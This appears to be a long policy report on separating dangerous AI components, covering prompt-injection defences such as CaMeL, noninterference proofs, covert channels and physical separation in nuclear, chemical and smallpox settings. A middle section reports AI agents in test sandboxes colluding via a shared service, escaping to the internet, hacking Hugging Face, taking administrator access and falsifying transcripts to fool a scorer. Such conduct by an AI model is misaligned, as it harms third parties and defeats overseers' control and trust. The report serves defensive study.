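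Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start agreeing to everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python is a poor language for the plans because some of its features make it hard to guarantee where information will go. It recommends a smaller language designed for security.

### Proofs about agents

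Tags protect data only if the interpreter never misses one. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL. The first occurs when a plan contains a condition that depends on a secret. CaMeL tags only the values that the plan actually changes, so a value that stays the same because of the secret gets no tag, even though it can reveal something about the secret to anyone who sees it. The second gap is in ordinary code outside the interpreter, which retries a plan after a refusal. Each refusal can reveal one yes-or-no fact, and nothing limits the number of retries.

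Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on to its result. In their examples, a label is a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret. Combining a value labelled {U} with one labelled {S} gives a value labelled {U, S}.

They proved that the language has a property called noninterference. Roughly, for any two secrets s and s′ and any public output o,

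P(o | secret = s) = P(o | secret = s′)

Here P is the probability of the output. An observer who sees only public outputs therefore learns nothing about the secret, except possibly from whether the program finishes. The proof applies to every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a proof-checking program.

On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. It was about as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, so LLMbda's security reduced usefulness less than CaMeL's checks did. These results cover only one group of tasks, however, and a proof about labels cannot establish that somebody chose the right labels.

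LLMbda would also make an inspector's work easier, because a programmer has to write an explicit instruction to treat untrusted data as trusted. The inspector could find every such instruction and ask the operator to justify it, but would still have to confirm that the operator is running the submitted program.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. CaMeL checks one action at a time while the plan is running, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the plan as a whole. CaMeLoT, their extension, converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take. It then checks all the paths before the agent uses any tool. A rule for the contract laboratory could be written as

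AG(order_run ⇒ run_approved)

AG means "at every point on every path", and the arrow means "only if", so no path may order an experiment before a person has approved it. If a plan breaks the rule, the software identifies the path that breaks it and prompts the planning model to fix the plan.

CaMeLoT can check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo in advance. The other six depend on facts available only while the plan runs, such as who can currently open a file. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for an agent in a computer-security team. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express. CaMeLoT sometimes blocks harmless plans because its analysis includes more repetitions of a loop than could occur. It can confirm that a plan includes an approval step, but not that the approver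 reads the request.

### What separation of duties achieves

Jing measured how much protection several barriers give when a system combines them. The starting assumption is pessimistic: the agent itself is hostile, or an attacker already controls it. The system divides the work among four roles:

- A **planner** drafts each action.
- A **policy gate** allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.
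- An **executor** carries out approved actions.
- An **auditor** reviews the record.

An approval applies only to the exact file that the gate examined, and the executor can use it only once.

Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. Of these, 54 were normal work, 74 were openly dangerous operations and 122 were disguised ones. Another 31 involved tampering with approvals, and 32 involved faults such as a missing policy file. The main measure is the share of disguised operations that succeeded, leaving out five that could not have run anyway. These are the results for four of the versions:

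| Version | Successes out of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full system with four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full system plus operating-system sandbox, as deployed | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox restricts which files a program can change, whether or not the gate allows the command. It stopped 27 of the 36 operations that got past the four roles, about a quarter of everything the deployed system stopped, so separation of duties accounts for only part of the improvement. The sandbox is effective because it acts on what a command does, whereas the gate has to recognise the command from its wording.

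The deployed figure comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran a relevant subset of the operations on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are almost identical, but this is partly luck, because the model had predicted a different set of five successes. More convincing evidence comes from a separate comparison, in which Jing ran 88 operations with and without the sandbox and 45 worked only without it.

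The protection also made the deployed system refuse 6 of the 54 normal tasks. The gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the gate approved work that the sandbox then blocked. These results come from a single-author preprint based on tests of one Windows computer, and it excludes agents that cooperate with one another.

A verifier could learn most from the faults that Jing found. Testing revealed four defects that Jing's review of the design did not. One of them let an agent reuse an old approval. The log of actions also lost 31% of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once, until Jing changed how the system saved them. Inspectors who only read the design and the logs could miss both problems.

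### From sandboxes to disconnected machines

A sandbox can be a set of operating-system restrictions on the code inside it, as in Jing's study, or a complete virtual computer. Both kinds block the code's direct access to the rest of the machine. A sandbox is still a logical barrier, because the code shares hardware with the system outside, and a flaw in the sandbox software can let something through. Separation kernels, which are very small operating-system cores that do little except keep programs apart, reduce that risk.

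Network filtering controls which other computers a machine can contact. Under default-deny, the planning agent's server might be able to contact only the company's customers, and not the institute or the laboratory. But filters work less well on the connections they allow. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an agent in a sandbox that permits email can still send out confidential data in a message that looks ordinary. Outsiders who monitor the traffic face much the same difficulty.

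A one-way link, or data diode, enforces the direction of traffic in hardware. Typically, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software setting can make data flow backwards. The contract laboratory could use one to send results to its customers. Orders could not come in over the link, so a person would have to enter them inside the building. A link that only brought data in would protect the laboratory's secrets but would let an agent send it orders.

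A disconnected machine has no network link. This blocks remote access in both directions, but people still have to bring in updates and take out results, usually on portable drives. Those drives and the people who carry them are interfaces too. Disconnection also does not separate programs on the same machine, or machines that share a network inside the building.

### The July 2026 containment failure

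OpenAI had many of these barriers in place when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer in the cloud. OpenAI had disabled the agents' internet access and meant to keep them apart from one another.

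The sandboxes were supposed to separate the agents from each other and from the internet, with one deliberate exception. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal service called Artifactory, which stored packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. Agents could leave information there for other agents, and they also found a way to reach the internet through it.

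Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, investigated independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Most seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

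Together, the agents did things that the investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. This illustrates Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' claim that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Testing each component separately may therefore underestimate what the components can do if a barrier between them fails.

OpenAI gives a timeline that shows several missed chances to restore the separation:

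| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents. |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail, and OpenAI opens a security investigation. |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents have restored both the message board and the internet access. |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. |
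| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate. Agents gain administrator access to one of its research clusters. |

One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the failure in July did not understand how significant these were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The rebuilding removed the message board only as a side effect, and agents reconnected soon after OpenAI restarted the tests with the rebuilt service. Reconnection took a few days at most, and the agents joined the components themselves, against the operator's wishes.

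Several barriers were missing or too weak. The sandboxes shared a service that agents could write to and that had broader internet access than it needed. Agents also obtained administrator rights over this service, which the principle of least privilege is supposed to prevent. At Hugging Face, some users' access credentials were publicly exposed, and the servers also had flaws.

OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards so it could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behaviour. But a verifier who wants to know what a model can do also has to test it with some safeguards off, so the tests that an agreement requires would need stronger isolation than ordinary use of the same model.

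Disconnecting the whole research network from the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have exchanged messages through Artifactory, which was inside that network. Giving every sandbox its own copy of the packages through a one-way link would probably have prevented both problems, but it would have been less convenient because researchers would have had to choose the packages in advance. OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

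The evidence has some limits. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

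Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though only on a small scale. The agents were apparently trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, but the transcripts could also mislead an inspector who relied on them. Jing's system keeps its record where the agent cannot alter it, and an agreement would need to require the same.

An inspector who checked each sandbox separately in June would have found internet access disabled and no direct connection between agents. To find the weakness, the inspector would have needed a list of every service the sandboxes shared, showing what each agent could write to that service and what else the service was connected to.

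## How separated parts can come back together

The service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared is one example of a wider problem with segregation, which is that parts that are harmless apart may do harm once something connects them. The institute's biology model, the planning agent and the contract laboratory could each pass every test separately and still be dangerous together. The connection could be a person who retypes one machine's answers into another.

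### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical as their number grows. A set of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more. For 20 components, that is 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations. A team that tested a thousand combinations a day would need almost three years, and one more component would roughly double the work.

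A rule about interfaces is much shorter. Twenty components have only 380 possible one-way links (20 × 19), so an agreement can list the permitted links and forbid all others. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, draws such rules as diagrams in which arrows show where information may flow directly. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Its diagram has no arrow directly from the private side to the network. The text of a message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address, which the network has to read, goes through a separate bypass.

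In the example agreement, one arrow could run from the biology model to a person and another from that person to the laboratory. These two arrows would not permit the model to bypass the person and reach the laboratory directly. But the diagram does not specify what the person must do, which Rushby treats as a separate problem.

The list also has to cover links between operators. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter on computers that hold secrets of several grades, describes how a limit on single machines can fail. Under the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, some machines could handle information from Unclassified up to Secret and others from Confidential up to Top Secret, but none could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. An engineer could still connect those two grades by joining one approved machine of each kind at the Secret level. Similarly,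 one company might lawfully connect its agent to the biology model while another connects its own agent to the laboratory. Linking the two agents would complete the forbidden combination, even though neither company has all three components.

### What noninterference guarantees

A diagram of permitted links protects nothing if information can get around it. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a precise test called noninterference, the property that Garby and colleagues later proved for their agent language. One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other sees afterwards. In Rushby's notation, slightly simplified:

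output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, v)), a)

Here s0 is the machine's starting state, α is any sequence of actions, and "run" gives the state the machine reaches after them. Part v then performs the action a, and "output" is the result v receives. "Purge" removes from α every action by a part that must not influence v. If v always receives the same result with and without those actions, they have no effect on v.

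Suppose v is the laboratory's ordering system and "purge" removes everything the biology model does. The equation holds if the laboratory receives exactly the same orders with or without the model's actions. As written, the equation also forbids the model from influencing orders through a person who reads its answer and then places an order. Rushby therefore adopts a later version, by Haigh and Young, which keeps an action in the sequence if a permitted intermediary acts after it.

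### How two secure systems can leak when joined

The original definition of noninterference covers only machines whose outputs follow exactly from their inputs. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a definition that applies to them must allow for chance. McCullough's version, generalized noninterference, requires roughly that anything observable on the public side of a system be compatible with any inputs on the secret side. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each satisfy such a property but violate it when joined.

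*Multilevel Security* gives a small example. An encryption device takes two secret bits, H1 and H2, and generates a random bit R. It combines them with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The public output is

L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R

The device also sends R to the secret side, so that the intended recipient can decode the message. An outsider who sees only L learns nothing about the message, because R makes L random.

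Now add a relay that copies bits from one place on the secret side to another. It is secure too, since it has no public output at all. If it feeds R back into the device as H2, the public output becomes

L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1

The two copies of R cancel, so the secret bit appears in public every time. Neither machine is faulty. The new connection runs only from secret to secret, so an inspector looking for links from the secret side to the public side would find nothing new.

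The trouble comes from feedback, in which a system's output returns to it as input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that the property survives joining without feedback, and gave a method of joining systems that preserves it with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several properties:

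| Property | Rough meaning | One-way chain | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Anything the secret side does is compatible with anything the public side does | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | What the public side sees is compatible with any secret inputs | Survives | Depends on the systems |

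McCullough defined a property called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that restrictive systems stay restrictive when connected to each other.

These properties either rule out useful behavior or miss some leaks. McLean prefers separability because it is simpler than restrictiveness and safer than noninference, but it also prevents the public side from affecting the secret side. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls separability secure under any reasonable definition but unrealistic to expect in practice. All the properties in the table also concern only what is possible, not how likely it is. A secret could raise the chance of some public answer from 50% to 99% without violating any of them, which is a serious gap for systems built on language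 models.

These findings still help with choosing which links to permit. An agent normally places an order, reads the result and changes the next order. If the laboratory sent its results only to a person, this feedback loop would become a one-way chain, which is much easier to reason about.

### Covert channels

Proofs and diagrams cover only the channels that somebody thought to include. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. The operating system can block the program from saving the data in a file or sending it in a message. But the program could also encode information in the size of its bill, or open and close a file that its owner is trying to use, so that "busy" stands for 1 and "free" for 0. It could even alternate between calculating and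 using the disk, which would change the computer's speed in a pattern that another program could read.

Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication at all. Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, would stop the leaks, but he considered this "quite impractical". Instead, a customer could specify in advance how the program may affect the rest of the computer, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity so that its effects match. Because this can use a lot of computing resources, he suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how fast the channel can carry information.

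Later standards took the cheaper choice. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, report that the Orange Book's higher grades ruled out channels through shared storage that carried more than one bit per second. *Multilevel Security* puts the best that developers have consistently achieved on ordinary operating systems at about the same rate. At that speed, what gets through depends almost entirely on its size:

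| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at one bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 | 1 second |
| An encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes |
| An instruction of 100 characters | 800 | 13 minutes |
| A 100-megabyte adapter | 800 million | 25 years |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 250,000 years |

A barrier can therefore be trusted to keep a large model's weights in one place, but not to stop every short message. Proctor and Neumann think most installations should not allow even slow channels, because a single yes-or-no answer may be the whole secret. Even a channel so noisy that it carries a millionth of a bit per second would deliver that answer in about twelve days. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang likewise find that a channel's capacity is not a sufficient measure of the danger, and they propose using a "small message criterion" alongside it.

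If a short message could cause harm, the receiving end must require something the message cannot supply. For example, a hidden signal telling the agent to start an experiment is useless if the laboratory accepts only orders signed by a named person.

An operator who wants to cheat can use something faster than a covert channel, such as a cable. Covert channels matter more when an insider or the agents themselves try to get around a barrier that the operator wants to keep. Even then, ordinary shared storage is the more urgent problem because it can carry far more than one bit per second, as it did between OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 incident. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents could hide messages in normal-looking text so well that a monitor who read everything would not notice. They present this as a threat to prepare for, not as something already common.

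### People as the connection

Proctor and Neumann describe a design with no covert channels between secrecy levels. Each level has its own computers, with no electronic connection to the others, and security fails only when people break the procedures. But as the procedures for moving information between levels become more complicated, accidents become more frequent and deliberate breaches easier to arrange.

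A person is also a fast channel by the standards of the Orange Book. Someone who types 40 words a minute transfers roughly 30 bits per second. At that rate, typing out a terabyte of weights would take about 8,000 years, but typing a 100-character instruction would take less than half a minute. The same person could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

Users can also combine products that developers tested separately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse combinations of models that are individually safe. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) found with their benchmark, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, that leading agents refuse harmful tasks far less often when they receive the tasks in parts.

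An agreement can regulate the few organisations that many users' work has to pass through. It can't supervise everyone who uses two lawful products together, and neither provider sees the whole job. But it could require contract laboratories to ask what each experiment is for, record who ordered it, and refuse customers who can't explain their own orders. The requirement to explain orders matters because someone who forwards an agent's instructions without deciding anything would still satisfy a rule that only requires a human between the agent and the laboratory.

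### Open weights and copied capabilities

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or limit what their owners connect them to. An agreement can still control the decision to publish, because an identifiable developer makes that decision at a particular time. The test before publication should assume that somebody will connect the model to every other freely available component.

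Even a careful test can become outdated, since another company may later release the missing part. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. If a test goes badly, the owner can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if the weights have been published, restrictions are possible only on whatever people would combine with them.

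Distillation copies a capability without copying any weights. An engineer sends one model many questions, collects its answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The copy may be worse than the original overall but good in the field the questions covered, which could be enough to complete a forbidden combination.

This weakens the reassurance that weights are too large to leak. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, 85 million tokens of biology text undid the weak filter. At four characters per token, that is about 340 megabytes, or roughly 1/3,000 of a terabyte. If the institute's model could write equally useful text, a customer could obtain all of it as ordinary answers through an interface the agreement permits. A larger model might need a different amount, so the figure is only a rough guide.

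An agreement could make copying slower and easier to notice. It could require the institute to verify its customers' identities, limit how many answers each receives, and look for customers who question the model systematically about a field. Several customers could still pool their answers. The agreement could also forbid its members to train on one another's outputs and let verifiers examine their training data. But distilling a narrow skill into a small model takes little computation, so verifiers who look only for large training runs would miss it. They also could not inspect a group outside the agreement.

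Open weights and distillation can spread models, but not a robotic laboratory. If the planning agent and the biology model both spread beyond their operators' control, the agreement could still regulate who may send work to the laboratory.

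## Physical separation in nuclear weapons, industrial plants and laboratories

Nuclear warheads and robotic laboratories do not spread by copying. For decades, governments and companies have kept dangerous physical items apart from whatever is needed to use them. Their experience is the best available evidence of how well separation works in practice and how much an inspector can learn.

### Warheads, locks and crews

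A nuclear weapon is ready for use once a working warhead is in the same place as a missile or aircraft to carry it and a crew able to fire it. Someone could then launch it by mistake or without authority.

The simplest barrier is distance. In Russia, the 12th Main Directorate, a separate branch of the defence ministry, looks after every warhead that is not mounted on a missile or aircraft. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes how, after an order to raise readiness, the Directorate's troops take the warheads out of storage in their containers, drive them to a meeting point and fit them to the missiles there. A flight crew gets custody of a bomb only once it is on an aircraft that is ready to take off. This process probably takes hours, and it needs two organisations to cooperate.

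US bombs in Europe are stored much closer to their aircraft, in vaults in the floors of the aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs. An aircraft already loaded with its bombs can take off in less than 15 minutes, and loading them from the vault probably adds to that time.

When warheads are kept this close to their aircraft, security depends more on locks and rules. Since the early 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with coded locks, which prevent a crew from arming a warhead until higher command sends the code. Under the two-person rule, access to a weapon requires at least two trained people, each able to recognise a wrong move by the other. Both barriers protect against thieves and rogue crews, but they don't restrain the government that owns the weapon, which can release the code in minutes.

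The most serious known lapse of recent decades happened in August 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded a B-52 bomber with six cruise missiles carrying live warheads instead of dummies. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several people were supposed to check the missiles in turn, but they skipped the check or looked at only some of them. The two-person rule didn't help, because everyone believed the warheads were dummies.

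The owners mostly check these barriers themselves. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, covered warheads mounted on long-range missiles but not those in storage. It expired in February 2026.

### Which states store warheads separately

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026. They count about 4,012 of these as deployed with missiles and aircraft, and the rest as held in central storage.

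| State | Warheads available | Usual peacetime practice |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States | About 8,100 together | Many on long-range missiles, ready to fire; weapons for bombers and shorter-range systems not mounted |
| France and the United Kingdom | About 500 together | Some on submarine missiles, ready to fire |
| China | About 620 | Nearly all stored apart; perhaps up to 34 deployed |
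| India | About 190 | Traditionally stored apart; perhaps a few on one submarine |
| Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | About 320 together | Probably in storage, though public evidence is thin |

China and India were long the main examples of states that kept warheads and missiles apart, but both now seem to be moving away from this practice. The evidence on China comes largely from the US Defense Department, which believes that a few mobile missile units may carry warheads during exercises. US officials have also told Kristensen and Korda privately that a Chinese submarine on patrol may be armed with nuclear weapons.

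India has begun to keep missiles in sealed canisters and to send a missile submarine on occasional patrols, which makes it harder to store warheads separately. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first it has put in that category (Outlook Business, 2026). These are outside estimates that no inspector has confirmed.

Both states probably made these changes because they feared losing the weapons to a surprise attack. A state with that fear wants its warheads ready to fire, and a submarine at sea cannot collect warheads stored on land. A government that adopts separation voluntarily may therefore abandon it when it no longer feels safe.

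### Checking that warheads are absent

Counting warheads in storage would bring foreign inspectors close to some of a state's best-kept secrets. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), instead proposes checking that sites outside storage hold no nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States would move their shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe to a few central stores. Inspectors would never enter these stores and would know only their coordinates and outlines. They could make random visits to the emptied sites near airfields and missile units.

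Neither side would have to reveal how many warheads it has. An empty bunker also contains few secrets, so inspectors could use instruments that no state would allow near a real weapon.

The arrangement would delay redeployment without preventing it, and each side could suspend it in a crisis. The central store that serves Russia's Kaliningrad region is more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Podvig expects that returning warheads to the region would be a deliberate and highly visible step. A state could also load bombs onto aircraft near the central store and fly them to almost any air base. But Podvig and Serrat point out that warheads need protection and maintenance, so a base could not keep them for long without facilities that an inspector would recognise.

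In March 2023 UNIDIR and its partners rehearsed such an inspection at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. The procedure had four steps:

1. The inspecting state gives at least 24 hours' notice that its team will arrive in the country, without naming the site.
2. On arrival, the team names the site, and the host must stop all movement of vehicles and equipment there.
3. The host takes the team to the site. This took about 90 minutes in the rehearsal, but an earlier treaty on conventional forces allowed nine hours, or 15 for places that were hard to reach.
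4. The inspectors compare the site with the host's diagram, choose buildings to enter, and confirm that any suspicious object is not nuclear.

The host has between 24 and 48 hours after receiving notice of an inspection to clear every site within reach. UNIDIR's partners therefore tried to watch the site by satellite. They approached six companies, but only two could take suitable pictures in time. Clouds then hid the site in the days before the inspection. A radar satellite, which works through clouds, detected what may have been a vehicle moving near a building that the host had declared unsuitable for weapons. Patchy coverage can still deter cheating, because the host doesn't know which satellites are being used to watch it.

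Inspectors used radiation detectors on some of the objects they found. They first measured the natural background, B, and then treated an object as suspicious if its neutron count exceeded

B + 4√B

With a background of 13 counts in 150 seconds, the limit was 28. But the host controls the surroundings and could hide a radiation source nearby during the first measurement. If that raised the background to 100 counts, the limit would rise to 140, and a weak signal from a real weapon could pass. Any test that relies on a baseline the inspected party can influence has this weakness, including a test of an AI model on the operator's own computers.

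The rehearsal also showed that the host shouldn't decide which buildings inspectors can enter. Under the draft rules, it could refuse entry to those it had labelled auxiliary. Podvig concludes that inspectors need the right to enter every building inside the fence. He adds that inspections rarely, if ever, uncover a violation directly. In past cases, a state's refusal to cooperate was the most reliable sign that it was cheating.

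### Reactor protection systems

A nuclear power station has a control system that adjusts the reactor's power and a protection system that shuts the reactor down when a reading passes a safe limit. The danger is that the control system malfunctions and the protection system fails to respond. If both systems depend on one sensor, a single false reading could make the control system raise the power and keep the protection system from shutting the reactor down.

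US regulators set separation rules for nuclear power plants in the General Design Criteria, which became final in 1971. Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separated enough from the control systems that what remains of it still meets all its requirements if any one control component fails, or any one component that both systems share. Criterion 22 covers the protection system's parallel channels, each with its own sensors and circuits. No earthquake, accident or maintenance job may disable the protective function by affecting several channels, and designers must use different types of equipment where practical.

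Criterion 24 allows limited connections between the protection and control systems. A protection channel may pass its readings to the control system through an isolation device, which keeps electrical faults from travelling back.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks a plant's design before licensing it. Its reviewers use the NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety*, which combines binding regulations with more detailed guides and staff positions. Which version of the industry standard applies depends partly on when the NRC licensed the plant, so two reactors can legally have different degrees of separation. Once a plant is running, inspectors stationed there watch tests and review maintenance records.

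Technicians can bypass this barrier in minutes, and they regularly do, because they have to take a channel out of service to test it. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the rules required the control room to show when a safety system is bypassed or out of order, a requirement the NRC lists as "Bypass and Inoperable Status Indication". An agreement on AI could likewise require that the verifier receive a signal whenever an operator opens a barrier for maintenance.

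The best-known failure of separation happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material sealing a cable opening, and the fire damaged about 1,600 cables. The emergency cooling systems were designed to be separate, but their cables ran close together, and one reactor lost all of its emergency cooling. Operators kept it cool with pumps meant for other purposes. Later rules required thick fire barriers between such cables, or at least 20 feet of space with nothing flammable in it, along with fire detectors and sprinklers.

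### Safety shutdown systems and Triton

Chemical plants apply the same principle under the international standard IEC 61511. The ordinary control system manages temperatures, pressures and flows. A separate safety instrumented system, usually with its own sensors, computer and valves, stops the process if a reading becomes dangerous. The standard grades each shutdown function by how often it may fail when needed. A level 1 function must fail less than once in 10 demands, a level 2 function less than once in 100, and a level 3 function less than once in 1,000.

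The company organises most of the checking, though at least one senior assessor must come from outside the design team. National safety regulators may also inspect, but the standard has no inspectorate of its own.

In 2017 attackers took over part of the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved from the company's office network to the plant's network, then to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. There they could install the malware now known as Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

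The plant shut down in June and again in August, and the August shutdown led investigators to the malware. The attackers had apparently triggered that shutdown by mistake. The controllers detected an inconsistency and stopped the process, as designed. If the malware had stayed hidden, the attackers might have been able to disable this protection and then cause a dangerous fault in the process.

The plant had bought a separate safety system, but a network connection and a key left in the wrong position had removed much of the separation before the attackers arrived. The system was probably left this way because it made the engineers' work easier. An inspector would have had to trace the network connections and look at the key to find the problem, and someone could have turned the key back in seconds after the inspector left.

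### When barriers fail together

One fire disabled several cooling systems at Browns Ferry, and one group of attackers got through several layers of protection in Saudi Arabia. When a single cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it common-cause failure. The NRC traces official concern about it to early 1969, when its predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for such weaknesses.

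The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much shared causes matter. Suppose that each of two similar barriers fails with probability p, and that a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If each barrier fails 1% of the time and they share no causes of failure, β is 0 and both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, β is 0.1, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%. Both barriers then fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

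The same calculation shows what helps most:

| Barriers, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, with no shared causes | 0.01% |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.10% |
| Two, with a hundredth of failures shared | 0.02% |

Adding a third barrier with the same weakness adds almost no safety, while removing most of the shared causes of failure makes the original two barriers about five times safer.

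In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey detected a problem and signalled two circuit breakers, either of which could have shut down the reactor. Both stuck, because they had the same design and had received the same poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment.

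Engineers estimate β from records of past accidents and faults, so β is less useful against an attacker who looks for a shared weakness. In the example agreement, the research institute and the contract laboratory might each require a password before the planning agent can connect. If both organisations use the same login service, one stolen administrator account could defeat both barriers. A verifier should therefore check what the barriers have in common as well as test each one.

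### The two smallpox repositories

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity. The fear is that live virus will get outside a secure laboratory and reach them. This had already happened on a small scale in 1978, when Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox and died. A laboratory in her building worked with the virus.

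WHO persuaded other laboratories to destroy their smallpox samples or hand them over. Since 1984 only two places have had permission to keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and a Russian repository that moved from Moscow to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams inspect safety and security at both, normally every two years, and an international committee reviews proposed research. With only two authorised sites, a small group of specialists can inspect both thoroughly and get to know them over many years.

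Inspecting a short list of sites, such as those in Atlanta and Siberia that hold smallpox, doesn't reveal samples kept elsewhere. In July 2014 staff clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox that probably dated from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in two of them. Samples can also be hidden deliberately. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after he emigrated that the programme had secretly produced smallpox for use in war.

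Reconnection time depends on who is trying to get the virus. The United States or Russia could take the virus out of its own freezer within hours, and WHO's inspectors would probably learn of it too late to prevent it. For everyone else, the closed repositories used to be an almost complete barrier, but they are a weaker one now that the virus's genome is public and laboratories can make long stretches of DNA. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA.

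WHO's rules partly address this. No laboratory outside the two repositories may have more than 20% of the smallpox genome, which in effect bars any of them from combining pieces into the whole genome.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

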